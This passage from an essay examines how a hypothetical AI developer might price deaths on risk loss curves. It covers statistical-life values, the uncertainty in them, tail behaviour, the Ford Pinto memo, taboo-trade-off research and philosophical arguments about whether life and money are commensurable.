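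Official values fall on both sides of these jumps. The EPA's guidelines for economic analysis (2024) give a central value of $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. The table compares it with values from the OECD and the Department of Transportation, and with two round numbers.

| Value of a death | Where it comes from | Chance of losing $1 billion or more | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | Round number | 0.1% | $3.2 billion |
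| $7.1 million | OECD, for its members | 0.1% | $7.3 billion |
| $8.5 million | OECD, for the United States | 0.3% | $8.7 billion |
| $10.7 million | EPA | 0.3% | $10.9 billion |
| $14.2 million | Department of Transportation | 2.1% | $14.4 billion |
| $100 million | Round number | 2.1% | $101 billion |

Even a routine update can move the reading. The Department of Transportation's value was $11.8 million for 2021 and $13.2 million for 2023. A developer that followed it would have reported a jump from 0.3% to 2.1%, although its systems were no more dangerous. (Part of the increase is inflation, and a careful modeller would raise the financial losses and the $1 billion threshold to match.)

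The invented example exaggerates the jumps because it has only four events. A model with thousands of events of different sizes would give a smoother curve, unless many of them cost slightly less than the threshold. Some readings barely depend on *v*. For example, the chance of losing $10 billion or more is 0.1% at every value of *v* in the table, because B wouldn't reach $10 billion until a death counted for well over $200 million.

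A tenfold error in either the probability of D or *v* changes the expected loss about tenfold. The official values in the table differ by a factor of two, while an estimate of 1 in 100,000 for an unprecedented disaster could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Analysts of air pollution have an easier task because they have records to work from, and the developer has no comparable records for D. *Uncertain Benefits Estimates for Reductions in Fine Particle Concentrations* finds that in Philadelphia, uncertainty about air quality and existing death rates has only a modest effect on the estimated benefits of cleaner air.

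### Why uncertainty about the price doesn't average out

Simulating more years reduces the error that comes from chance, but not the error in *v*, because the same *v* multiplies every death in every simulated year.

The EPA's value comes from 26 studies with estimates between $1.3 million and $30.2 million. The agency fits a Weibull distribution, a skewed curve, to these estimates, with a mean of $10.7 million and a standard deviation of $7.2 million. If the modeller draws a value independently from this distribution for each of the 100 million deaths in D, high and low values mostly cancel out, and the total has a standard deviation of $72 billion, less than 0.01% of its size. But if the modeller draws one value and applies it to every death, the standard deviation is $720 trillion, about two thirds of the total.

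For the average loss *L̄* over *n* simulated years that all use the same *v*, the variance is

Var(*L̄*) = E[Var(*L* | *v*)]/*n* + (E[*N*])² Var(*v*).

The first term comes from chance and shrinks as *n* grows. The second comes from not knowing *v*, and more simulated years don't reduce it. The formula assumes *v* is independent of which disasters happen. With the EPA's distribution for *v*, the second term gives the expected loss a standard deviation of $7.2 billion around a mean of $10.9 billion.

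Engineers call these two sources of error aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, and *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) shows how to keep them separate in an analysis.

The EPA's distribution is a rough guide to the uncertainty because it describes how much individual studies differ, not how uncertain their average is. The studies also date from 1974 to 1991, and the EPA acknowledges that they may reflect obsolete preferences. *Value of statistical life* combines seven reviews, each of which pools many studies, and gets a central value of $8.0 million with a 90% confidence interval of $2.4 million to $14.0 million. That interval still contains both values at which the developer's chance of losing $1 billion jumps.

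### One random price or several curves?

A modeller could draw a new *v* at random for each simulated year, along with that year's disasters, and plot a single curve. Analysts use distributions for *v*. For example, according to an EPA (2016) white paper, the agency used its own distribution in a formal uncertainty analysis of the Clean Air Act's benefits.

If the developer draws *v* from the EPA's distribution, its chance of losing $1 billion or more is about 0.8%. Any single value of *v* gives about 0.1%, 0.3% or 2.1%, and 0.8% is the average of these, weighted by how often the random *v* falls in each range. The averaged curve is therefore wrong both for someone who counts a death as $8 million, for whom the chance is 0.3%, and for someone who counts it as $14 million, for whom it is 2.1%. The expected loss doesn't have this problem. It is linear in *v*, so random draws give the same $10.9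 billion as using the mean.

The CCSP, a US government programme for research on climate change, objects to random draws on more general grounds. In its guidance on uncertainty, it reserves probability distributions for quantities that have a true value. A decision maker's own "value of life" is a choice about what is appropriate, so it has no true value. The CCSP recommends that people who are unsure what to choose try several values, for example from $0.5 million to $50 million, or find the value at which their decision would change. It notes that some disagree, such as Cyert and DeGroot, who treat a decision maker's own values as uncertain.

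A developer may not need an exact value of *v* if it knows the value at which its decision changes. The $1 billion safeguard against D pays for itself when *v* is above $1.9 million per death, so a developer choosing between values of $8.5 million and $14.2 million should buy it either way.

In practice, *v* depends on both facts and choices. Surveys and wages can help establish what Americans pay for safety, and a probability distribution can describe the remaining uncertainty. But whether to apply American values to deaths in Tanzania, or to add a premium for deaths caused by AI, is a choice. Treating *v* as a single random variable hides that choice inside a probability, so it is better to draw a labelled curve for each value of *v*, so that readers can use the one that matches their own judgement.

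Random draws make sense when the developer is predicting someone else's choice. Which value a regulator will use, for example, is a question of fact, as the CCSP also recognises. The modeller should then draw *v* once for each complete run of simulated years, because the regulator would apply the same value to every year in the run.

Leaving deaths off the money curve gives the same curve as setting *v* to zero, so it doesn't avoid the choice either. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* criticises the EPA for leaving the monetary value of cleaner air out of its analyses, and argues that such work has always involved uncertainty.

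### What happens to the tail

A tail often follows a power law, in which the chance of more than *n* deaths is

P(*N* > *n*) = *kn*^(−*α*)

for large *n*. The constant *k* sets the height of the tail, and *α*, the tail exponent, sets how quickly it falls. If *α* is 1.5, exceeding ten times as many deaths is about 32 times less likely. A smaller exponent means a fatter tail, and if it is 1 or less, the mean is infinite.

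Multiplying deaths by a constant *v* gives

P(*vN* > *x*) = P(*N* > *x*/*v*) = *kv*^*α* × *x*^(−*α*).

The conversion doesn't change the exponent *α*, so the tail keeps the same slope on logarithmic scales. Doubling *v* does make any given large loss more likely, by a factor of about 2.8 when *α* is 1.5. Whether the mean is finite depends only on *α*, so people can agree on that even if their values of *v* differ by a factor of a thousand.

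Financial losses have their own tail, and the total has the smaller of the two exponents. If financial losses had an exponent of 2 and deaths had an exponent of 1.5, the total would have an exponent of 1.5 for any *v* above zero. In the invented example, the slope between C and D on logarithmic scales is about −0.74 for money and −0.47 for deaths. After the conversion it is −0.48, almost the same as for deaths.

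A modeller who treats deaths in one disaster as worse than the same number of separate deaths might use *vN*ᵃ instead, with *a* above 1. Then

P(*vN*ᵃ > *x*) = P(*N* > (*x*/*v*)^(1/*a*)) = *k*(*x*/*v*)^(−*α*/*a*),

so the new exponent is *α*/*a*. If *α* is 1.5 and *a* is 2, the exponent falls to 0.75. The expected number of deaths is finite, but the expected loss is infinite.

The world's population limits the number of deaths, which makes the expected loss finite but heavily dependent on the largest disaster in the model. With the same exponents, raising the largest possible death toll from 82 million to 8.2 billion increases the expected loss about tenfold, whereas with *a* at 1 it would barely change. This is a practical reason to keep *a* at 1, because we can't determine from records of smaller disasters how large the worst one could be.

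### What the finished curve hides

A reader who sees a loss of $1.07 billion on the converted curve can't tell what happened. It could be event B, with 40 deaths and $500 million of damage, or 75 deaths and no damage, or damage alone. These cases call for different precautions. They also affect the company's finances differently, because no one will bill the company for the $568 million that represents B's deaths.

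Publishing *v* doesn't solve this, because many combinations of money and deaths still give the same total. Publishing curves for two values of *v* helps a little, because the area under each curve is the expected financial loss plus *v* times the expected deaths. Subtracting the area at $3 million per death from the area at $14.2 million, then dividing by the $11.2 million difference between the two values of *v*, gives the 1,006 expected deaths. But the two curves can't show how many people die at a particular point on either curve, because changing *v* can change the order of the years.

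The modeller can keep this information by recording money and deaths separately for every simulated year. The curve is built by stacking the years as horizontal bars, sorted by their total, and the modeller can colour part of each bar for money and part for deaths. The coloured areas show $150 million of expected financial losses and $14.3 billion for expected deaths. Deaths make up 53% of B's bar, 78% of C's and 99% of D's. The chart should also give these percentages as numbers, because a logarithmic axis distorts the lengths of the coloured parts.

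The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) compares communities' risks from 18 natural hazards in its National Risk Index. According to FEMA's *Expected Annual Loss*, the agency calculates losses to buildings, people and agriculture separately, then adds them together. It counts one death or ten injuries as $11.6 million. FEMA also keeps the separate figures, so readers can see how much of a county's loss comes from harm to people, but they can't tell one death from ten injuries by the dollar figure for people.

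Separate records also help when different models use different units. Murray and colleagues choose the unit of harm based on the type of risk, and use dollars for cyber attacks. A model of biological attacks might count deaths instead. If the combined results keep dollars and deaths in separate columns, a reader can change *v*, recalculate the totals and sort the years again without running a new simulation.

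## Why do people object to pricing lives, and what happens to companies that do it?

A developer that counts deaths in dollars has to write down a price for a life, and many people find this offensive however high the price is. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock (1997) use the title term for any explicit comparison or deal that violates deeply held intuitions about certain relationships and the values that belong to them. If a stranger asks a parent how many dollars their child is worth, the parent may find the question hard but will mostly be insulted by it.

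Most trade-offs are routine exchanges of money for things that anyone may buy, such as food or a house. In a tragic trade-off, both sides are sacred, as when a surgeon has one liver and two dying patients. The choice is painful, but few people would think the surgeon wicked for comparing the patients. A trade-off is taboo when one side is sacred and the other is ordinary, as when someone weighs a life against a sum of money.

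### Why a price offends

In Fiske's theory, people everywhere deal with each other in four basic ways. Families share what they have without keeping accounts, soldiers defer to officers, friends return favours in kind, and buyers and sellers use prices. People take offence when someone applies the rules of one relationship to another. Offering to pay your mother for Thanksgiving dinner would insult her, even though leaving a restaurant without paying for the same meal would be theft.

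Fiske and Tetlock rank the four in that order, from sharing at the top to prices at the bottom, and predict that people object most when someone puts a price on something that belongs under sharing. Most Americans would think it wrong to swap an eye for a kidney, and would be more shocked by an offer to pay a person's heirs $200,000 if that person commits suicide. The ranking is a general tendency, with exceptions in some cultures, and much of the support for it comes from examples and fieldwork rather than experiments.

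What people object to pricing also varies by time and place. During the American Civil War, a rich man could pay someone else to serve in the army for him, which would seem wrong today. In nineteenth-century West Africa, people could respectably discuss how many brass rods to exchange for a slave, but would have found it bizarre to put a price on a millet field.

People cross these boundaries constantly without admitting it. A driver who buys the cheaper of two cars, knowing it is slightly less safe, has accepted some risk of death to save money, though few drivers would say so. Fiske and Tetlock think people object when someone makes the exchange explicit. Officials who can't avoid such choices therefore tend to delay them, pass them to someone else or describe them vaguely, and Fiske and Tetlock expect candid reasoning to be the least effective way of escaping blame. A company that prints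 the price per death beside its loss curve is being very candid about the exchange.

### The hospital administrator

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked students from American campus political groups, from libertarians to Marxists, to judge five routine purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, such as votes, body parts and the right to adopt an orphan. The researchers measured moral outrage on a seven-point scale that combined anger, harsh opinions of anyone who would allow the deal, and a wish to avoid or punish such people. Average outrage was 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the routine ones, though the libertarians expressed little outrage at either kind.

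The researchers also asked the students to help campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Mainstream liberals and conservatives who had already read the list of taboo purchases were more willing to help, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, and argue that merely thinking about a forbidden exchange makes people feel tainted and want to reaffirm their values. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the list made the threat seem more real.

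The second experiment is closer to a company's position. Each of 228 participants read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who manages health care at a large hospital. In the taboo versions, he can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that will save five-year-old Johnny, or on better equipment and on salaries to attract good doctors. In the tragic versions, he has one liver and must choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old boy. Robert either finds the decision easy and makes it quickly, or finds it very difficult and makes it after much thought. Participants then rated the decision and their feelings about it, and said whether Robert should lose his job, whether he should escape punishment, and whether they would end a friendship with him over it.

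Average outrage, from 1 to 7, was as follows.

| Robert's choice | Quick and easy decision | Long and difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny over $1 million | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| $1 million over Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny over the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| The other boy over Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Participants respected Robert more for agonising over a choice between two children, but less for agonising over a choice between a child and money, even if he saved the child. Thinking for a long time raised their outrage by almost two points when he saved Johnny and by just over half a point when he didn't. Participants most wanted to punish Robert when he thought for a long time and then kept the money.

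The experiment doesn't separate time from difficulty, because the slow Robert also found the decision hard. Participants may have disliked him for being tempted, not for being careful. Johnny is also a named child whom Robert can save for certain, whereas an AI developer's curve covers small risks to people nobody can identify, which may provoke less anger. But a company that declines to pay for safety may provoke more, because it can give the money to its shareholders, whereas Robert would have spent it on a hospital.

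### How wording changes the reaction

The $1 million in Robert's story would presumably have helped other patients, since better equipment and doctors save lives, but Tetlock and colleagues treated spending it that way as an ordinary use of money. If Robert had told the public that he was choosing between Johnny and the patients a new scanner would save, the same decision would have looked like a tragic trade-off instead of a taboo one.

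*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people respond to taboo trade-offs with outrage but often go along with them after someone redescribes them as routine or tragic. The new description can contain new information, so a change of mind doesn't prove that the outrage was shallow or that a company just needs a better press office. For example, someone who learns that the money will save other patients has a good reason to change their mind, provided that the claim is true.

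Objections to pricing can also affect the price itself, because some people refuse to answer survey questions about what they would pay for safety. *What's bad is easy*, a paper on taboo values, raises the problem of how to interpret these refusals. The person may be exercising a right not to answer, or may have wanted a say but been shut out by a badly worded question. If researchers drop everyone who refuses, they estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) only from the people who objected least to the question.

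### What Ford calculated

Ford is the best-known company to have priced a death. In the 1970s it sold a small car called the Pinto, whose fuel tank sat behind the rear axle and could rupture in a rear-end collision. Most people who know the story know the version in Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), which accused Ford of waiting eight years to make cheap improvements because a cost-benefit analysis, with a dollar value for human life, had shown that making them sooner wouldn't be profitable.

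Ford's analysts wrote a memo that put a price on each death. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces the calculation, which compares the benefits of preventing fuel leaks with the cost of modifying each vehicle.

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
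| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

The memo was about fuel leaks in rollovers, not the Pinto's fuel tank. It covers 12.5 million vehicles, including 1.5 million light trucks, while Mother Jones counted just over two million Pintos on the road. Its heading refers to a static rollover test, which checks whether fuel leaks when a car turns over, but the Pinto became notorious for fires after rear-end collisions. (The heading places this test in federal safety standard 208, although the main federal rule on fuel leaks is standard 301.) According to Overlawyered, a blog about American litigation, the law professor Gary Schwartz showed in his 1991 article *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* that the memo did not deal with Pintos, rear-end collisions, or what Ford might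 have to pay victims in court.

Ford's analysts were doing roughly what a government agency does when it considers a new safety rule, rather than calculating profit. The $49.5 million would have gone to people who avoided being burned or losing a car, not to Ford. A company interested only in profit would have estimated its legal bills instead.

Even the $200,000 figure came from the government. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, had calculated it in 1972 as the cost to society of a death on the road. NHTSA added up costs such as funerals and did not estimate what people would pay to be safer.

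The memo's result depended on the low value it used for a death. With everything else unchanged, the benefits exceed the costs once a death is valued at more than about $690,000. That is roughly $5 million in today's money, well below the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation now uses. Americans in the 1970s were poorer and would have paid less for safety, so the modern value is too high for a fair test, but the government figure in the memo was still a bad guide to what drivers wanted. A better criticism of Ford is that it accepted a convenient figure without asking what the figure measured.

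### How the Pinto became a legend

The Pinto's safety record was more ordinary than its reputation. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) repeats several of Schwartz's comparisons. In one year, there were 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos, compared with 7.3 per million small cars and 6.8 per million vehicles of all types. The Pinto's death rate from all accidents was 8.7% below the average for the smallest class of car in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976.

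The Pinto's record was worse in rear-end fires, the kind of accident that made it famous. Between 1975 and 1980, its rate of deaths in these fires was about 22% higher than that of comparable cars. That comparison is unreliable because it includes the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank at the back and so made the Pinto look worse, and later Pintos with a safer design, which made it look better. But the Pinto failed rear-end crash tests that a rival, the Chevrolet Vega, passed. In June 1978 Ford agreed to a recall, which NHTSA expected to cover about 1.4 million cars, to fit a longer filler pipe and a plastic shield for the tank.

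The idea that Ford executives looked at a memo and chose to let people burn is also doubtful. Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, use original documents and interviews to argue that nobody at Ford decided to sell an unsafe car, and that the design came from the routine work of separate departments. This is perhaps more worrying than a deliberate decision, because a company can't prevent such a failure by forbidding memos.

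The legend still affected Ford. Indiana prosecuted the company after a fatal crash, and hostile publicity before the trial presented Ford as trading lives for dollars, according to the law professor Richard Epstein. The court moved the trial some fifty miles because local jurors might be prejudiced. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980, but the memo is better known than the verdict.

### What the law asks for and what juries punish

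American law has sometimes encouraged the kind of analysis that juries dislike. Two weeks before a California jury began considering a lawsuit over a Pinto fire, the state's supreme court clarified how to judge whether a product's design is defective. One of its standards depends on whether the design's benefits outweigh its risks. According to *Polishing up the Pinto*, Schwartz thought this standard encouraged manufacturers to weigh safety against cost, but he also thought many were reluctant to do so because jurors still found it unconscionable.

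In July 1999 a jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion in a case about a fuel tank, and the New York Times reported that a paper trail had hurt the company. The punitive damages, meant to punish rather than compensate, later fell to around $1 billion. We can't infer from the verdict how much the written analysis added to the award, because the jurors also heard about the injuries and the design. But the verdict shows that the possible loss is far larger than the cost of most safety analyses, and a company's lawyers may well advise against writing one.

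That advice can make products more dangerous. Suppose the invented AI developer could spend $18 million a year on a safeguard that eliminates event B, which would kill 40 people. Each year, the safeguard would prevent $10 million in expected financial losses and 0.8 expected deaths.

| Value of a death | Yearly value of the safeguard | Worth $18 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths left out | $10 million | No |
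| $200,000, as in Ford's memo | $10.2 million | No |
| $8.5 million, OECD value for the United States | $16.8 million | No |
| $14.2 million, Department of Transportation | $21.4 million | Yes |

If the developer leaves deaths out of the analysis to avoid putting a price on them, it rejects the safeguard. If event B then happens, the victims' lawyers can show the jury an analysis that counted the company's money but ignored 40 deaths. If the developer prices each death at $14.2 million, it buys the safeguard, which prevents event B and the lawsuit.

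The economist W. Kip Viscusi has proposed that companies use the government's value of a statistical life (VSL) in their safety decisions and receive legal protection in return. The case for this is strong where companies would otherwise avoid the analysis or value a life at a figure like $200,000. A company would no longer take an extra legal risk by doing the analysis, and it would have to value its customers' lives as highly as the government does.

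But the protection would depend on which official value the law accepted. If a company could choose among different agencies' values, it would be tempted to use the lowest. A legislature could solve this by naming one value and updating it every year.

A company can also use the correct price and still produce a dishonest analysis. At $14.2 million per death, the $1 billion safeguard that halves the chance of event D is worth about $7.2 billion a year. If the developer put the chance of D at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000, the safeguard would appear to be worth only $715 million, and the developer could refuse it while using the official price. Courts would therefore have to examine the whole analysis before granting any protection, which would give companies less of the certainty they want.

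The protection might also go too far if it covered compensation, so it would be better to limit it to punitive damages. A company that sensibly declined an expensive safeguard has still left other people with the risk, and it can pay for the harm without a jury condemning it.

### Is the outrage evidence?

Jurors who get angry at a company for pricing lives may have noticed a real wrong, because the company's owners may keep the money saved by skipping a safeguard while other people bear the risk. By contrast, when a road agency decides that a crash barrier costs too much per death prevented, the savings stay with taxpayers, many of whom drive on the road. Car buyers at least choose the car and may pay less for it, but the people an AI disaster would kill may never have used the product.

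There may also be good reasons to ban some exchanges entirely. Fiske and Tetlock suggest that people may prohibit sales of certain things to stop the rich from exploiting the desperate. Econlib, an economics website, describes surveys in which 90% of people opposed markets in organs and adoption. Tetlock has studied whether this opposition is pure feeling or depends on what people expect such markets to do. If people object because they expect the poor to suffer, they are making a prediction that evidence can support or undermine.

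As evidence about whether a death should count for $8.5 million or $14.2 million, outrage is nearly useless. Ford's memo would probably have offended readers at either figure. The reaction also varies with politics and wording, and in the hospital experiment participants judged Robert more harshly for saving Johnny slowly than for saving him quickly, although the child lived both times. One can defend them, because a man who hesitates over $1 million might refuse at $2 million. But a developer can't buy every safeguard, and if it never weighs lives against money deliberately, it has no way to check whether it treats one risk consistently with another. (It could also stop making the product, and for event D some people would say that it should.)

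Anger at pricing lives is mostly a good reason to ask who benefits from a decision and who bears the risk. Juries care about both, and a loss curve doesn't show either. A developer should record, next to the curve, who could be killed and whether they agreed to the risk. If it turns down a safeguard because the same money will prevent more deaths elsewhere, it should also record where the money went. This turns a taboo trade-off, between lives and money, into a tragic one, between some lives and others, but only if the company really spends the money on safety; otherwise the record is a false excuse.

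Leaving out the price of a death gives a company little protection. An F-N curve contains no dollars, but it still proves that the developer knew of a 2% yearly chance of killing 40 people. Jurors might be just as shocked by a refusal to spend $18 million if the analysis gave no price per death. With a price, the company can at least explain why it refused one safeguard and bought another.

A developer should choose the value it places on a life before it sees what each safeguard costs, give its reasons, and apply the same value to every decision. If it tries several values after seeing the costs, its record will look like haggling over particular deaths, and the developer may indeed be haggling. It can still draw curves at other values to show how much depends on the choice, as long as the record makes clear which value it used and that it chose that value before it knew which safeguards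 would pass.

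## Are life and money incommensurable?

Choosing a value for *v* in advance keeps a developer consistent, but it doesn't make the value right. Some philosophers think no value could be right, because life and money are incommensurable, meaning no common scale of value measures both.

This claim is easy to confuse with a stronger one. Greek mathematicians called the side and the diagonal of a square incommensurable because no ratio of whole numbers relates their lengths, as the philosopher Ruth Chang recounts in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013). The diagonal is still longer. In the same way, someone could deny that a life is worth any number of dollars and still be sure that 5,000 deaths are worse than a lost wallet. Chang uses a separate word, incomparable, for two things that have no ranking at all. (Writers differ on these words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's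 *Incommensurable Values* calls two things incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good.)

Other people think that comparing a life with money is morally wrong even if it is possible. The outrage experiments in the previous section mostly measured this objection, which doesn't imply that a comparison would give a false answer.

Incommensurability also doesn't mean that a life is worth more than any sum of money. Chang imagines an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but works only 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. If saving lives always came first, the doctor would be wrong to spend time this way, and Chang thinks the doctor isn't wrong.

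### What the argument needs

The argument against a single loss axis is that putting every loss on a money scale requires an exchange rate that ranks every pair of outcomes, and that no such rate exists for life and money. If both claims are true, the axis misdescribes what people lose.

It is hard to deny that the axis needs such a rate. The formula *M* + *vN* turns every outcome into a number, so under it any two outcomes are either equally bad or one is worse. If we could only rank disasters, a modeller could still sort the simulated years, but the distances between them and the area under the curve would mean nothing. The expected loss therefore depends on a common unit, even when everyone agrees on the ranking.

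The conclusion is less damaging than it sounds, because a scale can misdescribe values and still be useful. Aristotle denied that money measures everything of value but, according to Chang, hinted that an agreed unit of currency could measure goods well enough for practical purposes.

### The case against an exchange rate

Suppose the developer can afford to eliminate only one of two events. Eliminating A would save an expected $20 million a year, and eliminating B would save an expected $10 million and 0.8 lives a year. After careful thought, the directors decide that neither choice is better. They then learn that eliminating A would save another $1,000 a year. If the choices had been equally good, the extra $1,000 would make eliminating A better. But the directors will probably still think that neither is better. In that case the choices weren't equally good to begin with, and no exchange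 rate between lives and money fits the directors' judgement, because any such rate would make one choice better or the two equal.

The philosopher Joseph Raz applied the small-improvement argument to someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Making the legal career slightly better wouldn't settle the choice.

The argument relies heavily on people's reactions, which can mislead. If two large jars of coins look about equally full, adding one coin to the left jar won't convince anyone that it now holds more. Yet either one jar holds more or they hold the same number. The directors may likewise fail to see a ranking that exists. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes a related objection, that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in words such as "better".

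Raz also argues that refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of having a companion. Most people, for example, would be indignant if a stranger offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Someone who does weigh the two may live well and isn't irrational, but can't have that kind of relationship.

Chang replies that people refuse the trade in only one direction. They won't sell a friendship for an ordinary sum, but they would gladly spend money to gain one. If friendship and money were incomparable, the direction shouldn't matter. Similarly, someone who would be outraged by an offer of $1 million to let a child die might willingly pay $1 million to save one. This suggests that lives and money can be ranked, with a life far above ordinary sums. Raz's argument is also about close relationships. It explains why a mother shouldn't put a price on her son, but a company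 has no such relationship with the millions of strangers its products put at slight risk.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value things in different ways, and that some comparisons have no point. Ranking every work of art ever made would be boring and useless, so in her view there is no truth about how they rank. In a more serious example, a woman can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. The woman would ordinarily ask what she owes to her mother and to her friend, not which is worth more.

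Chang objects that people sometimes have to make the comparisons that Anderson thinks pointless. A developer setting a safety budget has to make one, because it must either spend $18 million on the safeguard against B or keep the money. But Anderson's example still raises a good question, because the developer may owe safety to the people it endangers, and we can't measure that duty by adding it to the expected loss.

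The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling are the best-known critics of pricing lives in American policy. In *Pricing the Priceless* (2002), they attack cost-benefit analysis of environmental rules. According to the Social Science Library, they think money can't meaningfully describe human life, health or nature.

Ackerman and Heinzerling compare a day of skiing, a day of construction work and drinking 20 litres of water that contains arsenic at an old legal limit. Each carries a risk of death slightly below 1 in 1 million. They think the government has the most reason to act on the water, because nobody agreed to drink arsenic. This is a good objection to using the same *v* for every death, but a modeller could answer it by using a higher *v* for risks that people haven't accepted.

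In one example, students opposed building a ski resort in a wilderness but said they would ski there if it were built. They gave one answer as citizens and another as consumers. So even a perfect measure of what people pay for safety would not settle whether a government should use it, because the same people might vote for something else.

### Parity, vagueness and budgets

Chang accepts that one thing can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another, but denies that the two must then be incomparable. She thinks they can be "on a par". Mozart and Michelangelo were creative in such different ways that it would be odd to call them exactly equal, but we can still compare them. We could imagine a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last, until we reach one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. If Mozart is comparable with that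 last sculptor, and no small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, he is comparable with Michelangelo too.

The same reasoning applies to life and money. Saving 0.8 lives a year is plainly better than saving $1, and if we raise the $1 one dollar at a time, no single increase should make the two incomparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this reasoning exploits the vagueness of "comparable". Similar reasoning would prove that nobody goes bald, because losing one hair never makes a person bald.

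Even if Chang is right that two outcomes can be on a par, meaning comparable but neither equal nor one better than the other, a modeller can't represent that on a loss axis. Two points on an axis are either in the same place or one is further to the right.

The philosopher John Broome thinks that apparent incommensurability is really vagueness. One death is worse than a small financial loss, but may be less bad than an enormous one. Believers in incommensurability think that over some range of losses in between, neither is worse. The ends of that range are presumably blurred. Near the lower end, it would be false that the financial loss is worse, but neither true nor false that the death is worse.

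Broome's "collapsing principle" rules this out. If it is false that the financial loss is worse, and not false that the death is worse, then the death is worse. The range would therefore need sharp ends. Broome finds that hard to believe, so he concludes that the whole range is vague. Many philosophers have offered counterexamples to the principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also casts doubt on the argument. The principle is the weak point because it counts a claim as true when it isn't quite true.

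The developer is in a better position if Broome is right than if Chang is. On Broome's view, many exchange rates would be acceptable ways of making a vague comparison precise. Each would rank every outcome, but none would be the single correct rate.

A more practical reply is that every safety budget implies an exchange rate between deaths and dollars, whatever philosophers think. But a developer's choices may imply only a range. One that buys the $1 billion safeguard against D and refuses the $18 million one against B has acted as if a death counts for between $1.9 million and $10 million. It might also have refused the second safeguard only because it had run out of money.

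The reply is strongest against inconsistent budgets. If the developer refused the safeguard against D but bought the one against B, it would spend about $10 million per life saved after refusing to spend $1.9 million per life. But we can criticise this without pricing a life, by counting how many lives the same money could save. The developer needs a price to decide when to stop spending on safety.

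Doing without a price on life is also risky. Suppose the directors start with a plan that saves $10 million and 0.8 lives a year. They swap it for one that saves $20 million and no lives, because they think neither is better. Later they swap that for a plan that saves $9 million and 0.7 lives, because they can't rank those two either. The final plan saves fewer lives and less money than the first, although neither swap looked like a mistake.

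In such cases, Broome recommends treating an earlier choice as settled unless one openly repudiates it. This gives a developer a good reason to adopt one exchange rate and keep to it, even if others would have been equally acceptable.

Ranking risks is also harder without a rate. Suppose the directors can't rank 40 deaths against a loss of $500 million. Under one plan, a failure kills 40 people if it happens in summer and costs $500 million if it happens in winter. Under another, it costs $499 million in summer and kills 39 people in winter. If summer and winter are equally likely, the second plan gives the same chances of slightly better outcomes. But in either season, the directors may be unable to say that the second plan's outcome is better. The philosopher Caspar Hare argues that people should choose the second plan in such cases, though others disagree. Using a loss curve means accepting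 Hare's answer, because the curve records how likely each outcome is but not the season in which it happens.

### Does it help to price risks instead of lives?

Many economists would say this dispute misses the point, because the VSL is a price for small risks, not for lives, and people can trade small risks for money without believing that money could replace a person. This is a good defence when a town asks its residents to pay for a crash barrier that will protect them. It is weaker when the people at risk haven't agreed to the risk, when they are almost certain to die, or when the victims are known in advance.

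Suppose event B threatens each of the developer's 10 million users equally, so that each has an 8 in 100 million chance of dying in it each year. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per statistical life, fair compensation for that risk is $1.14 a year per user. The developer probably wouldn't pay this, but if it did and the users accepted, they would have little reason to complain that it had traded their safety for money.

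In *Trying to value a life*, Broome (1978) notes that most people now accept that such a test justifies a project only if the losers actually receive the compensation. A price can measure how much an imposed risk costs people, so the deaths can still go on the curve. But pricing the risk doesn't give the developer permission to impose it, particularly on users who would have refused $1.14, or any sum.

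The defence fails when death is nearly certain, because no payment is enough. Broome compares money with roses. Perhaps no number of roses would make up for a day of rain, but that would be because roses are a poor measure of the value of fine weather, which nobody would call infinite. Similarly, the lack of a sufficient payment for near-certain death shows that money is a poor measure of the loss, not that a life is infinitely valuable or incomparable with money.

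The hardest cases have identifiable victims, as in Broome's paradox of the construction worker. In another of his examples, a computer has put the names of a project's future victims in a sealed box. He thinks a government that keeps the box closed and approves the project is taking unfair advantage of people's ignorance, because those named would refuse any sum if they knew. Under the method, a project that kills 1,000 unknown people can even rank above one that kills a single known person.

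Broome concludes that ignorance should make no difference, whether or not anyone could remove it. I don't think this is right when nobody knows who will die. Someone who buys a lottery ticket for $1 hasn't cheated the seller, even if one ticket is certain to win, unless the buyer has already seen the winning number. If the developer's tests reveal that event B would kill patients at one particular hospital, the developer can't keep using a price that those patients would accept only because they don't know this.

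Hammitt and Treich note that most societies seem to spend more to save identified people than anonymous ones. The economists William Gould and Richard Thaler find that a society's preferences before it knows who will fall ill can conflict with its preferences afterwards, even if it knew all along how many people would fall ill.

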